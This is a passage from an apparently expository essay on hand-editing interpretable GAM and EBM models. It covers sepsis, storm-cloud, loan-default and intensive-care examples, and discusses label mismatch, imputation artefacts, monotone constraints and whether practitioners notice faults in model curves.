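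The tool also keeps a history of every edit, with its time and a message in which the user can explain it. Users can return to any earlier version, and they must confirm each edit before saving the model. The history helps an auditor find and reverse a questionable change, but someone still has to recognise that the reason was wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot guarantee that users will not overfit the model, introduce bias or deliberately manipulate predictions.

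### The physician's edits

The sepsis data cover 26,564 children from a large hospital. The model has seven numeric features: age, temperature, oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate and two blood pressure readings. Heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure are recorded as differences from the normal value for the child's age. Another 83 features record whether a particular word, such as "fever" or "fall", appears in the short note on why the child came to hospital. The model's AUC was 0.865 on a test set of 20% of the data. The physician shared a screen with three other researchers and discussed each edit with them before making it.

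The temperature curve is roughly U-shaped, as it should be, because both fever and an abnormally low temperature can be signs of severe sepsis. But it has a peak near 96°F (35.6°C). The physician knew of no reason for a child at 96°F to be at higher risk than one at 95°F, so they replaced the scores between 95 and 96.5°F with a straight line.

At the other end, the curve is nearly flat from 100 to 104°F, with a dip between 103 and 104°F (39.4 to 40°C). The researchers thought fever-reducing drugs could explain the flatness. They suspected the dip appeared because doctors were waiting to see whether the drugs worked, so some children started sepsis treatment only after the period covered by the model. The physician flattened the dip, worried that it would make children look healthier than they were. The physician also used the monotonicity tool to remove several small dips between 104 and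 105.5°F that made no physiological sense.

The physician called removing unpredictable behaviour "deeply safer", and said it would be terrible if a child died because their temperature fell into one of the dips and the model raised no alarm. This is a good argument for filling the dips, but isotonic regression also lowered the scores of some children whose temperatures were slightly lower than those in the dips.

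The breathing-rate curve is lowest at about five breaths per minute below the official normal rate. The researchers left this alone because healthy people tend to breathe at the lower end of the normal range. At more than 21 breaths per minute below normal, the risk fell as breathing slowed further. The researchers knew of no physiological explanation for this, so they flattened that part of the curve. They also made the curve rise between 7 and 40 breaths per minute above normal.

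For this last edit they considered interpolation. The curve would have looked smoother and more plausible, but it would have lost a useful plateau between 8 and 28. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. Isotonic regression kept most of the plateau.

For systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, the risk peaked at 15 points below normal and fell at even lower pressures. Very low readings can be a sign of sepsis, but they can also be measurement errors. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had a reading more than 20 points below normal. The physician gave every reading below −15 the peak score of 0.38. They also smoothed some fluctuations between 60 and 80 points above normal, but left in place a sudden rise in risk above 95, where most readings are probably errors.

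### A preference for false alarms

The physician accepted that the blood pressure edit could raise the predicted risk for healthy children with faulty readings. Missing a case of sepsis is worse than raising a false alarm, so the physician wanted the model to treat errors and outliers as high risk. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

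The physician did not consistently favor false alarms over missed cases. Neither the peak at 96°F nor the rise at very high blood pressure had a physiological explanation. The physician kept the rise because false alarms were the safer mistake, but removed the peak, which lowers the scores of children near that temperature.

A hospital can also express this preference through the cut-off for an alert. Suppose missing a case is k times as bad as a false alarm. For a child with a risk of p, an alert has an expected cost of 1 − p, and no alert has an expected cost of k·p. The hospital should raise the alert if

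p > 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 19, the cut-off is 5%. Using this cut-off applies the same preference to every child without changing the predicted risks. If the physician raises some scores to avoid missed cases and the hospital then chooses a low cut-off for the same reason, the preference counts twice for those children. Raising a score makes more sense where the model probably underestimates the risk, as it may for children whose very low blood pressure is real.

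In *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning*, Gomes, Dhanoa and colleagues (2025) tested several models on children who came to a London emergency department. One model used information from triage, the first assessment on arrival, to predict which children would receive antibiotics by injection or drip. They chose a cut-off that would catch about 73% of these children, to match the estimated sensitivity of doctors' judgement. At that cut-off, only 10% of the alerts were correct, so there were about nine false alarms for every correct alert.

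### Predicting treatment or predicting sepsis

The edits are meant to make the sepsis model follow a child's physiological risk, but its label records whether the child received treatment for sepsis. A child with sepsis whom doctors failed to treat counts as a negative case, and a child without sepsis whom they treated as a precaution counts as a positive one. Wang and colleagues describe the scores on the temperature chart as the log odds of dying from sepsis, but the label does not record deaths.

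Gomes and colleagues report that 1,138 children in their data received antibiotics by injection or drip, but only 443 of them (39%) stayed in hospital on antibiotics for more than two days, which paediatricians usually take as a sign of serious infection. Some of the others may have had sepsis and recovered quickly, but many probably did not have it.

There are good reasons to use treatment as the label anyway. Gomes and colleagues, who openly predict treatment decisions, point out that sepsis has no definitive test. The newest criteria for diagnosing it in children rely on organ damage and were designed to predict death, so they do little to help identify children early. Death is too rare to train on, because only three of the 35,795 children in their dataset died.

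The dip at 103 to 104°F shows how the choice of label affects an edit. The chance of treatment at given features x is

P(treated | x) = P(sepsis | x) · P(treated | sepsis, x) + P(no sepsis | x) · P(treated | no sepsis, x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of feverish children have sepsis at both 102°F and 103.5°F. At 102°F, doctors promptly treat 90% of the children with sepsis and 5% of the others, or 13.5% of all the children. At 103.5°F, doctors wait more often and promptly treat only 60% and 3%, or 8.7% overall. The model correctly learns a dip in treatment at 103.5°F, although the risk of sepsis is the same at both temperatures.

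Flattening the dip gives children at 103.5°F a score that corresponds to 13.5%, the share that doctors would treat promptly if they acted as they do at 102°F. This is not the children's actual chance of prompt treatment or their chance of having sepsis. It may well be a better basis for an alert than 8.7%, but nobody can check it against the hospital's treatment records, because the original dip will always match them more closely.

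The same problem affects recalibration. A common method keeps each child's score s but fits two new numbers, a and b, so that the predicted risks match the observed rates:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·s)))

If the hospital fits a and b to treatment records, the average prediction will match the treatment rate again. The dip will not return, because children with equal scores will still get equal risks. But if the edits raised the average predicted risk, recalibration will lower the predictions for other children, and the new probabilities will still describe treatment.

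To obtain probabilities of sepsis, the hospital would need a sample of children whose records doctors had reviewed for signs of sepsis, including children who received no treatment. A few hundred cases might be enough to estimate a and b, but not to check the blood pressure edit, because only about 0.4% of children had such low readings. If the hospital only wanted to raise an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores, it could skip recalibration, but it would have to choose a new cut-off because the edits change the scores.

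Developers could also replace the label and retrain. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* used records from five US health systems to predict whether a child would develop sepsis within the next 48 hours. A GAM trained on such a label might not learn the dip, or it might show that the dip reflects a real difference in risk. Nobody appears to have compared retraining on a new label with editing the model.

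### No published results from hospital use

Wang and colleagues report no performance figures for the edited sepsis model. They planned to adapt it for use in a large hospital and monitor it in a longitudinal study, but searches of the web and PubMed found no published results from either. It is therefore unknown whether the edits helped or harmed any children.

Studies of other sepsis tools show that such an evaluation is feasible. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a commercial model at two emergency departments, where a high score triggered an alert to nurses. In an interview for CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI*, two researchers describe their cluster randomised trial, in four Colorado emergency departments, of a tool that predicts septic shock. The trial measured the tool's effect on treatment and outcomes.

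### An edited model for storm clouds

Mitchell and colleagues do report scores from before and after editing an EBM, which they built to find overshooting tops in satellite images. These are domes that form where a storm's rising air pushes through its flat cloud top, and they often accompany hail, tornadoes or heavy rain. For each pixel, the model uses the cloud's brightness, texture and temperature, plus a term for each of the three pairs of these features.

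They too had a label that did not match their goal, but they chose it knowingly. Marking overshooting tops by hand is laborious, so they trained the model on radar data that show convection, the strong vertical air movement in storms. Overshooting tops occur only where there is convection, but most areas of convection don't have one. They planned to edit the resulting convection detector so that it would detect overshooting tops instead.

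The researchers edited two curves. The brightness curve had an unexpected spike for dark pixels, which they first assumed were shadows cast by overshooting tops. When they marked the pixels on the images, they found small, low clouds and other dark areas instead, so they flattened the spike. They then stretched the texture curve and moved it down, so that strong texture counted for more and slight texture counted against an overshooting top. They left the pair terms unchanged, so shadows still raised the score through those terms.

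The test images came from 2024, while the training images came from 2021 and 2022. The results are for about 10.7 million pixels, with the convection data as the correct answer:

| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 14,959 | 30,755 |
| False alarms | 13,891 | 32,424 |
| Missed pixels | 198,196 | 182,400 |
| Recall (share of convection found) | 0.070 | 0.144 |
| Precision (share of detections correct) | 0.519 | 0.487 |
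| Heidke skill score | 0.119 | 0.216 |

The Heidke skill score, which is 0 for results no better than random guessing and 1 for a perfect result, nearly doubled, but the edited model also marked more than twice as many pixels. Both models used a cut-off of 50%, and a lower cut-off would have made the unedited model mark more pixels too. Mitchell and colleagues note that raising a model's intercept has the same effect as lowering its cut-off, and their edits may partly have had this effect. A fairer test would lower the unedited model's cut-off until both models marked the same number of pixels. They do not report this comparison, or one with a retrained model.

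Finding more convection also may not mean finding more overshooting tops. If an image has 100 pixels of convection and only 30 belong to overshooting tops, a perfect detector of overshooting tops would appear to miss 70. Mitchell and colleagues therefore put little weight on these scores and also look at individual images. In one, both versions found five clear overshooting tops. The edited model also marked three more possible ones, for which the evidence was weaker, and made two obvious mistakes.

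Editing could not correct some errors. The model confuses overshooting tops with other cold, textured parts of storm clouds because its three features look the same for both. Reducing the weight of temperature or texture made it miss more real overshooting tops, so the researchers suggest adding a feature, such as the height at which the lowest layer of the atmosphere ends. This would require retraining.

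They also found that too much fine-tuning by hand made the model worse. They recommend basing the first round of edits on the training data and only then checking the validation data, so that the validation data remain a fair test. They say researchers will need a large set of hand-labelled images to measure how well the edited model detects overshooting tops. With such a dataset, researchers could also retrain the model on the right label and compare it with the edited version.

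## Loan default: data scientists disagree about what to edit

One physician made all the edits to the sepsis model, so nobody knows whether a second would have made the same ones. Wang and colleagues also gave GAM Changer to seven data scientists, who each worked alone on the same model of loan repayment. They disagreed about whether one of the model's curves needed editing, and two who made the same edit had different reasons.

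### Seven volunteers and a list of suggested edits

The model was trained on public records from LendingClub, a US online lender. It uses 18 features, such as credit score and loan amount, to predict whether an applicant will repay on time. A higher score means a safer borrower, whereas in the medical models it meant a patient at greater risk. Wang and colleagues chose lending because they thought people could judge such a model without specialist knowledge.

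The participants had answered an advertisement on the issue board of the InterpretML library. All seven had built GAMs at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Each joined a video call of about an hour and received a $25 gift card. After an eight-minute tutorial, they edited the model while thinking aloud. They could choose from a list of suggested tasks, such as making the credit-score curve rise throughout, smoothing a sudden drop for loans between $2,000 and $4,000, and lowering the score of people with more than seven mortgages, and could also edit however they liked.

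On a seven-point scale, they rated GAM Changer an average of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. All seven gave top marks to its monotonicity and deletion tools. But they were volunteers who already used GAMs, and some may have wanted these particular tools. One of GAM Changer's developers had invited five users from an InterpretML discussion of monotone models to join the study.

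The ratings do not show whether the edits were good, and Wang and colleagues did not test the edited models on later loans or compare them with retrained ones. The only evidence about results is one participant's remark, given without figures, that enforcing monotonicity and removing small bumps had made the participant's own models more accurate in deployment. The study affected no real loan applications, so the harm in this case is only potential.

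### The debt-to-income curve

The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a person's income that goes to paying debts. In the LendingClub model, the score rises as this ratio goes from 0% to 3%, stays roughly level up to 8%, then falls until 40%. Lenders would expect the fall, but the rise is more surprising because it means the model treats people with almost no debt as riskier than people with a little.

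Five of the seven participants thought the rise made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. They still disagreed about what to do:

- One raised the low scores to the level of the plateau, expecting other features, such as the number of open accounts, to account for inexperience.
- Another made the same edit, but because they did not want a model "to punish people with no debt".
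- A third, who worked in healthcare, was uncomfortable raising the scores and would have asked finance experts first.
- A fourth kept the rise and only smoothed out small bumps, which they blamed on overfitting.

Wang and colleagues do not report what the fifth did with the curve, or what the remaining two did. The list of suggested tasks also included raising the score for low debt-to-income ratios, so the two who raised it may partly have been following the list.

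The participants' reasons need different evidence. A lender can check whether the bumps are overfitting by testing the model on loans it was not trained on. The expectation that other features would account for inexperience is also a factual claim, but it doesn't hold for this edit, because training had already divided the effect between the debt curve and the term for open accounts. Flattening the debt curve removes its share of the effect and leaves the other term unchanged. The other term could take over that share only if someone retrained the model.

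Not wanting to punish people for having no debt is a value judgement, so it can't be refuted with loan records, but lenders can use those records to estimate its cost. Suppose the model gives some applicants with very low debt an 85% chance of repaying, and flattening the curve raises their scores by 0.25, which increases their predicted chance to about 88%. If the original estimate was right, 1,000 loans to such people will produce 150 defaults, 29 more than the edited model predicts. A lender may accept those extra defaults to give new borrowers a chance, but should budget for them.

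Lenders can also learn from such an edit more easily than hospitals can. If the edited model approves people whom the original would have refused, their repayments will show which model's estimate was closer. The lender will lose money on some of these loans, but sending asthmatics home to learn their true risk could kill them.

### Whether retraining is more objective

One participant worried that editing gives people too much freedom: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The participant still thought the tool was useful for fixing obvious errors and liked its edit history because auditors could review it.

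Another participant thought retraining a model until it learned the expected patterns was more "objective" than editing it. At work, this person trained several models with different settings and chose one that was accurate and had the expected trends. The data limit this method more than they limit editing, because every candidate model has to fit them. But someone still decides which trends to expect and stops retraining when a model shows them. This choice can be harder to audit than an edit, because there may be no record of the rejected models and the chosen one may differ from them in every curve.

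Most of the participants already changed their models in other ways. One healthcare participant removed features whose curves looked wrong, after discussing them with domain experts. At one finance participant's company, a legal compliance team inspected the model and decided which features to keep.

### Explaining a refusal

US lenders that refuse someone credit must give reasons in an adverse-action notice. With a GAM, a lender can take the reasons from the terms that lowered the applicant's score most. It might then tell an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 1% that they have too little debt, which accurately describes the model but sounds absurd.

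Two participants said that this requirement obliged them, at work, to remove counterintuitive patterns. These two were the ones who flattened the rise in the debt curve, although both had said it made sense. One of them said that refused applicants phoned to demand an explanation, and wanted a model that was easier to explain on those calls. Their edits may therefore reflect the rules of their industry more than patterns in who repays loans.

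A practitioner in the InterpretML discussion gave a similar example, in which a lender tells someone that their debt is "both too high and too low". An applicant has only one debt ratio, so a single curve cannot produce both reasons for the same person, but two applicants could receive letters giving opposite reasons.

Instead of editing the model, the lender could add a better measure of borrowing experience to the data and retrain the model. If the five participants were right, the real reason for the low score is a lack of borrowing experience, which a lender could state without embarrassment. If the rise in the debt curve shrank after retraining, this would support the participants' explanation, and refused applicants would get a more useful reason.

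### Monotone curves during and after training

A developer who wants the score never to rise with debt can change the curve after training, as in the sepsis model, or constrain it during training. With the constraint, the computer rejects any tree split that would make the score rise with debt. *Monotonic Constraints*, a documentation page from another software library, scikit-learn, illustrates this method with artificial data in which the outcome mostly rises with one feature but also fluctuates. The constrained model's predictions follow the general trend without the fluctuations.

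Another InterpretML documentation page, *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, also advises changing the curve after training, because a constrained model may compensate through a correlated feature.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 loan applicants have almost no debt, and their repayment records justify a score 0.40 lower than everyone else's. The number of accounts has no effect of its own, but 160 of these 200 have few accounts, compared with 80 of the other 800. The developer requires that low debt never reduce the score. The table shows the results of applying isotonic regression after training, and of retraining under this constraint to minimise the squared error in the scores.

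| Applicants | Number | Score as learned | Changed after training | Constrained during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, few accounts | 160 | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| Low debt, many accounts | 40 | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| More debt, few accounts | 80 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| More debt, many accounts | 720 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Isotonic regression gives everyone the same score, so the penalty for low debt disappears. Under the constraint, the model instead penalises people for having few accounts. The 160 applicants with low debt and few accounts still score 0.25 below the largest group, compared with 0.40 before. The 80 applicants with more debt and few accounts now face the same penalty, although nothing in their records justifies it. The lender might never notice, because "too few accounts" would sound like a reasonable explanation in a refusal letter.

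The constrained model also fits the original scores better, because it keeps more of the pattern that the developer wanted to remove. Its total squared error is about 15, compared with 26 for the other model. A lender who chose between the two by accuracy would probably pick the constrained model.

Constraints make more sense when the true relationship is known to be monotone. InterpretML's developers make an exception for such cases in the discussion and give physical systems as an example. But no physical law makes people with less debt more likely to repay, and the participants had a plausible reason why they might not be.

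Constraints are also less flexible than edits. In InterpretML, a developer can require a feature's whole curve to rise or to fall, but cannot set different directions for different parts. One participant in the LendingClub study wanted to set different directions for insurance claims, which he expected to be most common among children and older people. GAM Changer would let him make the curve fall on the left and rise on the right.

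Changing the curve after training also has difficulties. One user in the discussion pointed out that when a curve has a large step in the wrong direction, a smoothing method cannot determine which side to correct. In the loan model, raising the scores of people with very low debt increases the lender's risk, while lowering the plateau penalises people with modest debts. Isotonic regression does some of both, but the two participants who removed the rise only raised the low scores. If a feature's overall effect must be monotone, InterpretML's developers also advise excluding any pair that contains it, because pair terms can undo the change.

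### How often people notice faults

All of this depends on someone noticing the strange part of a curve. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists do so in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They gave each of 11 employees of a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had a GAM, and the other five had a less readable model with SHAP explanations.

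The researchers had put four faults into the data. For one of them, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38, which four of the 11 participants questioned. Three noticed that education appeared as two separate features, three questioned the arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. On average, each participant found one of the four faults.

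Even this rate is inflated, because the researchers asked directly about each affected feature and counted any confusion or suspicion. Participants did better on two broader questions, including whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work. One participant using the GAM saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues do not report these results separately for each tool, but they compared the tools in a survey of 197 data scientists. Those who saw a GAM read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those who saw SHAP explanations. *NODE-GAM* (2021), a paper on a neural version of the GAM, cites this result as evidence that people can interpret GAMs. It also cites a study in which doctors could interpret GAMs and another in which GAMs helped people find more patterns than a decision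 tree did.

But people who find a chart easy to read may still not question it. For about half of the survey participants, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Only 18.3% of all participants gave the model a low rating for deployment, and only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis on the single-feature charts, which shows the numbers that an editor would change.

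Experience seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. In the survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage when 12 experts and 11 novices answered questions about a model with SHAP explanations. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices did well because they studied every plot, while the experts skimmed. The study had no planted faults, so it does not show who would be better at finding them.

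*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

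No such difference appeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated each price before they saw the model. The difference returned in the fourth experiment but disappeared when a message warned participants about the unusual apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

These participants were using a model to judge individual cases, not looking for faults in it. The researchers found the bathroom problem by reading the model, and used it to design the unusual apartments. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. Their results are therefore a stronger warning for a loan officer who sees the calculation beside each application than for someone editing the curves.

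The third experiment suggests that an editor could try sketching the expected curve before looking at the learned one. A spike at age 38 would then stand out, because few people would draw one. So would a rise at very low debt, however, and an editor who trusted the sketch too much might remove a pattern that correctly predicts who repays.

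## Intensive-care deaths: traces of missing tests and of treatment habits

Researchers planted the spike at age 38 in the census data, but hospital data often contain similar faults by accident. Doctors do not order every test for every patient, and most fitting methods need a number for every feature, so someone has to fill in the missing results. The values they choose can cause sudden dips in a model's curves. Doctors' treatment habits can also cause dips, but those dips need a different correction.

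Many of the examples come from MIMIC-II, a public dataset of intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. The version used here has 17 features and 24,508 patients, 12.25% of whom died. The studies of these data warn that faulty models could endanger patients, but none reports that a model harmed a patient.

### A heart rate of zero

The pneumonia records contain a simpler fault. For 91% of the patients, the recorded heart rate is 0. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded rates between 40 and 120 and concluded that hospital staff had entered 0 for rates in this range because they considered them normal. Previous users of the data had not noticed this.

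Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, examined the curve that an EBM learns from these records. A heart rate recorded as 0 contributes −0.04 to the score. Very low and very high heart rates raise the score, as they should. The model has no data for rates from 38 to 125, so it draws a flat line there at +0.22. For a patient otherwise at the average log odds, the model predicts a risk of about 10.5% if a normal heart rate is entered as 0 and 13.2% if it is entered as 80.

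This does no harm as long as staff keep entering 0 for normal rates. If the hospital connects monitors that send the real rates, the model will overestimate the risk of nearly everyone with a healthy pulse. Overestimating risk is the safer error for admission decisions, but it could fill beds with patients who don't need them.

Chen and colleagues corrected the curve by lowering the flat line to about the level of the patients with a 0. They say that replacing the zeros with heart rates spread evenly between 38 and 125 and retraining the model would give a similar result. Editing the model and repairing the data give similar results here because the patients without a recorded rate have a separate place on the curve, where their risk is easy to read.

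A test set from the same records cannot show whether this edit is right, because it contains no patients in the edited range. Every accuracy figure would stay the same even if the new line were badly wrong. The line is probably slightly wrong, since a patient with a resting heart rate of 120 is likely to be sicker than one with 70. Only real heart rates could show how the risk changes within the range.

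The same records contain a 0 for most patients' blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the model lowers its predicted risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy. The pattern is true and useful, but it depends on doctors' habits. If a hospital began testing everyone, healthy patients would no longer have a 0, and the model would lose this sign of health.

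### A dip at the average value

In MIMIC-II, the most striking fault concerns the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A low ratio means the lungs work poorly. Chen and colleagues explain that doctors can pinch a patient's fingertip and often don't measure the ratio if the colour returns quickly.

As a result, 60% of the patients have no measured ratio. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, these patients all had the average of the measured values, 323.6. Filling gaps with estimates is called imputation, and the average is perhaps the most common estimate to use. Other studies of MIMIC-II, which may have prepared the data differently, have an average of about 332. The model's risk curve falls as the ratio improves, but it also drops sharply at the average and rises again just after it.

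An invented example shows how this happens. Doctors measure the ratio in 400 of 1,000 patients and get an average of 320. The other 600 breathe well, and 30 of them (5%) die. An analyst then enters 320 as the ratio for each of those 600.

| Oxygen ratio | Tested patients | Deaths among them | Risk of tested patients | Patients after imputation | Risk after imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 35 | 35% | 100 | 35% |
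| 220 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 100 | 25% |
| 320 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 700 | 7.1% |
| 620 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

After imputation, 700 patients have a recorded ratio of 320 and 50 of them die, so the model gives all 700 a risk of 7.1%. This is nearly right for the 600 untested patients but far too low for the 100 whose ratio really is 320. If the untested patients had been sicker than the others, perhaps because some died before anyone could take blood, the curve would have a spike at 320 instead of a dip.

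### Why smoothing the dip fails

A doctor who sees this dip might draw a straight line across it, as the physician did with the sepsis curves. On the log-odds scale, a line from 25% at a ratio of 220 to 10% at 620 passes through about 20% at 320, which is right for the 100 tested patients. The new curve looks more plausible, but it also gives a risk of about 20% to the 600 untested patients, who are the majority. The model now predicts about 121 deaths among them, when only 30 occurred.

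Chen and colleagues conclude that no reasonable edit to the curve can fix this, because low-risk and higher-risk patients are at the same point on it. They recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1, and retraining the model. In the example, the untested patients then get a predicted risk of 5%, and the tested patients at 320 get 20%.

Someone who can't retrain the model could do much of this by hand. They could add a separate entry for "not tested", copy the score from the dip into it, and draw the line across the dip for everyone else. The untested patients would keep their 7.1%, and the tested patients would get 20%. This works only if the hospital's software stops filling in the average for missing tests before it calculates the score, so even editing the model requires a change to the data.

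Smoothing during training can make the error worse. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of GAM to MIMIC-II, including one that uses splines, which are smooth curves. The spline can't drop sharply enough at the average, so it bends over a much wider range and underestimates the risk for patients with ratios from 300 to 600. The EBM's jagged curve at least keeps the error in one place, where a reader can see it. The spline model's AUC is 0.828, compared with 0.834 for the EBM, so the problem is hard to detect from test-set performance.

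### More elaborate ways to fill the gaps

More advanced imputation methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other features. MissForest uses a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), while nearest-neighbour imputation averages the values from the most similar patients. Chen and colleagues tried both on MIMIC-II. They believed most of the missing oxygen ratios would have been near 1,000, which they describe as healthy, but both methods filled in much lower values.

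A likely reason is that these methods can learn only from patients for whom doctors measured the ratio. If doctors measure it mainly when they suspect a problem, an untested patient will probably have better lungs than a tested patient with the same age, temperature and blood pressure.

These errors are harder to see than a dip at the average. Suppose a method spreads the 600 untested patients in the example evenly over the four ratios. This adds 150 untested patients, of whom about 7.5 die, to the 100 patients at 120, of whom 35 die. The estimated risk at 120 falls from 35% to 17%, but the whole curve still slopes smoothly down from left to right. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in the real data, where the advanced methods lowered the predicted risk of patients with ratios anywhere from 0 to 800. They warn that these methods could do more harm than using the average. The methods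 also produced many small spikes in the curve for urea.

To find bad imputations automatically, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that measures how sharply each curve bends at every bin. It marks roughly the most extreme 5% of bins and checks whether the bin containing the feature's average is among them. It flagged four of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II, including heart rate, whose spike was too small for the researchers to have noticed. The program works for imputation with the average or median, but it wouldn't catch the errors that MissForest spreads over a whole curve.

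*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) advises developers to train an EBM with a unique code for missing values and look at the curves before imputing anything. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024), which reports a survey of clinicians, also recommends interpretable models that can handle missing values without imputation.

### Finding out why a value is missing

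A unique code also helps show why values are missing. If a laboratory loses blood samples at random, patients without a result should have the same average risk as everyone else. The terms of an EBM are centred, so the contribution of the missing code should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues divide this contribution by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and reject the idea that values are missing at random if the ratio is too far from zero. They rejected it for bilirubin, which is measured in blood to check liver function.

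They compared this check with Little's test, the standard method, on artificial datasets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of patients' ages were missing. When the ages were missing completely at random, the new check raised a false alarm in 8%, 0.5% and 0.5% of the datasets, respectively. Little's test did so in 3.5% to 7%, close to the 5% it is designed to allow. But Little's test detected every dataset in which the gaps depended on other features, while the new check missed about one in ten. The new check's main advantage is that users can see the result on the curve.

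Chen and colleagues also trained EBMs to predict which values would be missing. For seven of the nine features with gaps, the AUC was above 0.84, and for sodium it was 0.99. The curves showed why the gaps were predictable. Bilirubin belongs to a large panel of blood tests that always includes sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result nearly always has a sodium result. Urea was missing more often when a patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors saw less need for the test.

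These patterns reflect one hospital's habits, so a model that gives untested patients a separate score is correct only while doctors keep choosing tests in the same way. When a hospital changes its testing rules, developers should check the scores for missing values first, and they may need to retrain the model on records from after the change.

### Dips at round blood pressures

Treatment can cause a dip in a risk curve even when no values are missing. In MIMIC-II, the EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure has dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues say treatment probably causes these dips. The risk of death rises with blood pressure until the pressure reaches a level at which doctors treat more aggressively, so patients just above that level do better than patients just below it.

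The explanation is compatible with the dataset, which stores each patient's worst reading from the first 24 hours in intensive care. Treatment could have followed that reading and improved the patient's chances. Caruana also warns that jumps at round numbers are "almost always" due to human, social or policy effects. But Chang and colleagues don't compare how often doctors treated patients on either side of each dip, and one of their experiments gives a reason to doubt the explanation.

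In that experiment, Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' features but replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a smooth spline model. The true blood pressure curve therefore had no jumps. The EBM and another tree-based model still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a fitting method can produce such jumps and drops whatever the true pattern is. At least two of the three dips could therefore come partly from the method.

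Recording habits are another possible cause. If staff round the readings they take by hand, while machines record exact values, patients at exactly 200 may differ from patients at 198 in ways unrelated to treatment. A dip near a published cut-off doesn't prove much either. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* found that published cut-offs often only mark the middle of the original study's patient group.

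Treatment records could help decide between these explanations. If treatment causes the dip at 200, the share of patients who receive blood pressure drugs should jump at 200. At a hospital where doctors start treatment at 190, the dip should appear at 190. If the fitting method produces the dip, it should also appear when researchers fit the model to artificial outcomes that have no dip, as happened at 175 and 225.

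### When a dip holds information about care

Smoothing a dip is the right correction if the fitting method caused it, but if treatment caused it, smoothing hides useful information and still leaves the predicted risk too low.

Suppose that patients with a blood pressure near 200 have a 20% risk of death without a certain drug and a 10% risk with it. Doctors give the drug to 20% of patients just below 200 and to 80% of patients just above. The observed risks are

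below 200: 0.2 · 10% + 0.8 · 20% = 18%

above 200: 0.8 · 10% + 0.2 · 20% = 12%

Filling the dip raises the predicted risk above 200 from 12% to 18%. Doctors deciding whom to treat need the risk without the drug, which is 20%. The 18% is too low, even though it looks plausible, because some patients below 200 also received the drug. Treatment lowers the curve on both sides of 200, and the dip shows only where the amount of treatment changes suddenly.

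The dip can also help measure how well the drug works. The risk falls by 6 percentage points while the share of treated patients rises by 60 points, so the drug lowers a treated patient's risk by 6/0.6, or 10 points. Economists and medical researchers call this method a regression discontinuity. It relies on patients just above and just below 200 being alike in everything except treatment, so it would fail if staff rounded the readings of sicker patients differently. In this example, the result suggests doctors should consider giving the drug to more of the patients just below 200.

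As with the asthma pattern, neither plain retraining nor more records from the same hospital would remove the dip. Pooling records from hospitals with different cut-offs would blur the dip, but the treatment effect would remain in the curve. A better repair is to add the treatments to the data and estimate the risk with and without them. This requires enough similar treated and untreated patients.

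Some uses don't require a correction. A hospital that wants to forecast how many patients will die under its current practice should use the observed 12%. Caruana likewise considers the pneumonia model good enough for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### Fifteen clinicians judge 126 rules

In all these cases someone has to notice the fault, and an intensive-care doctor may not have time to study dozens of curves. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, looked for a faster way to collect doctors' knowledge. They also used MIMIC-II, but their model was made of rules instead of curves.

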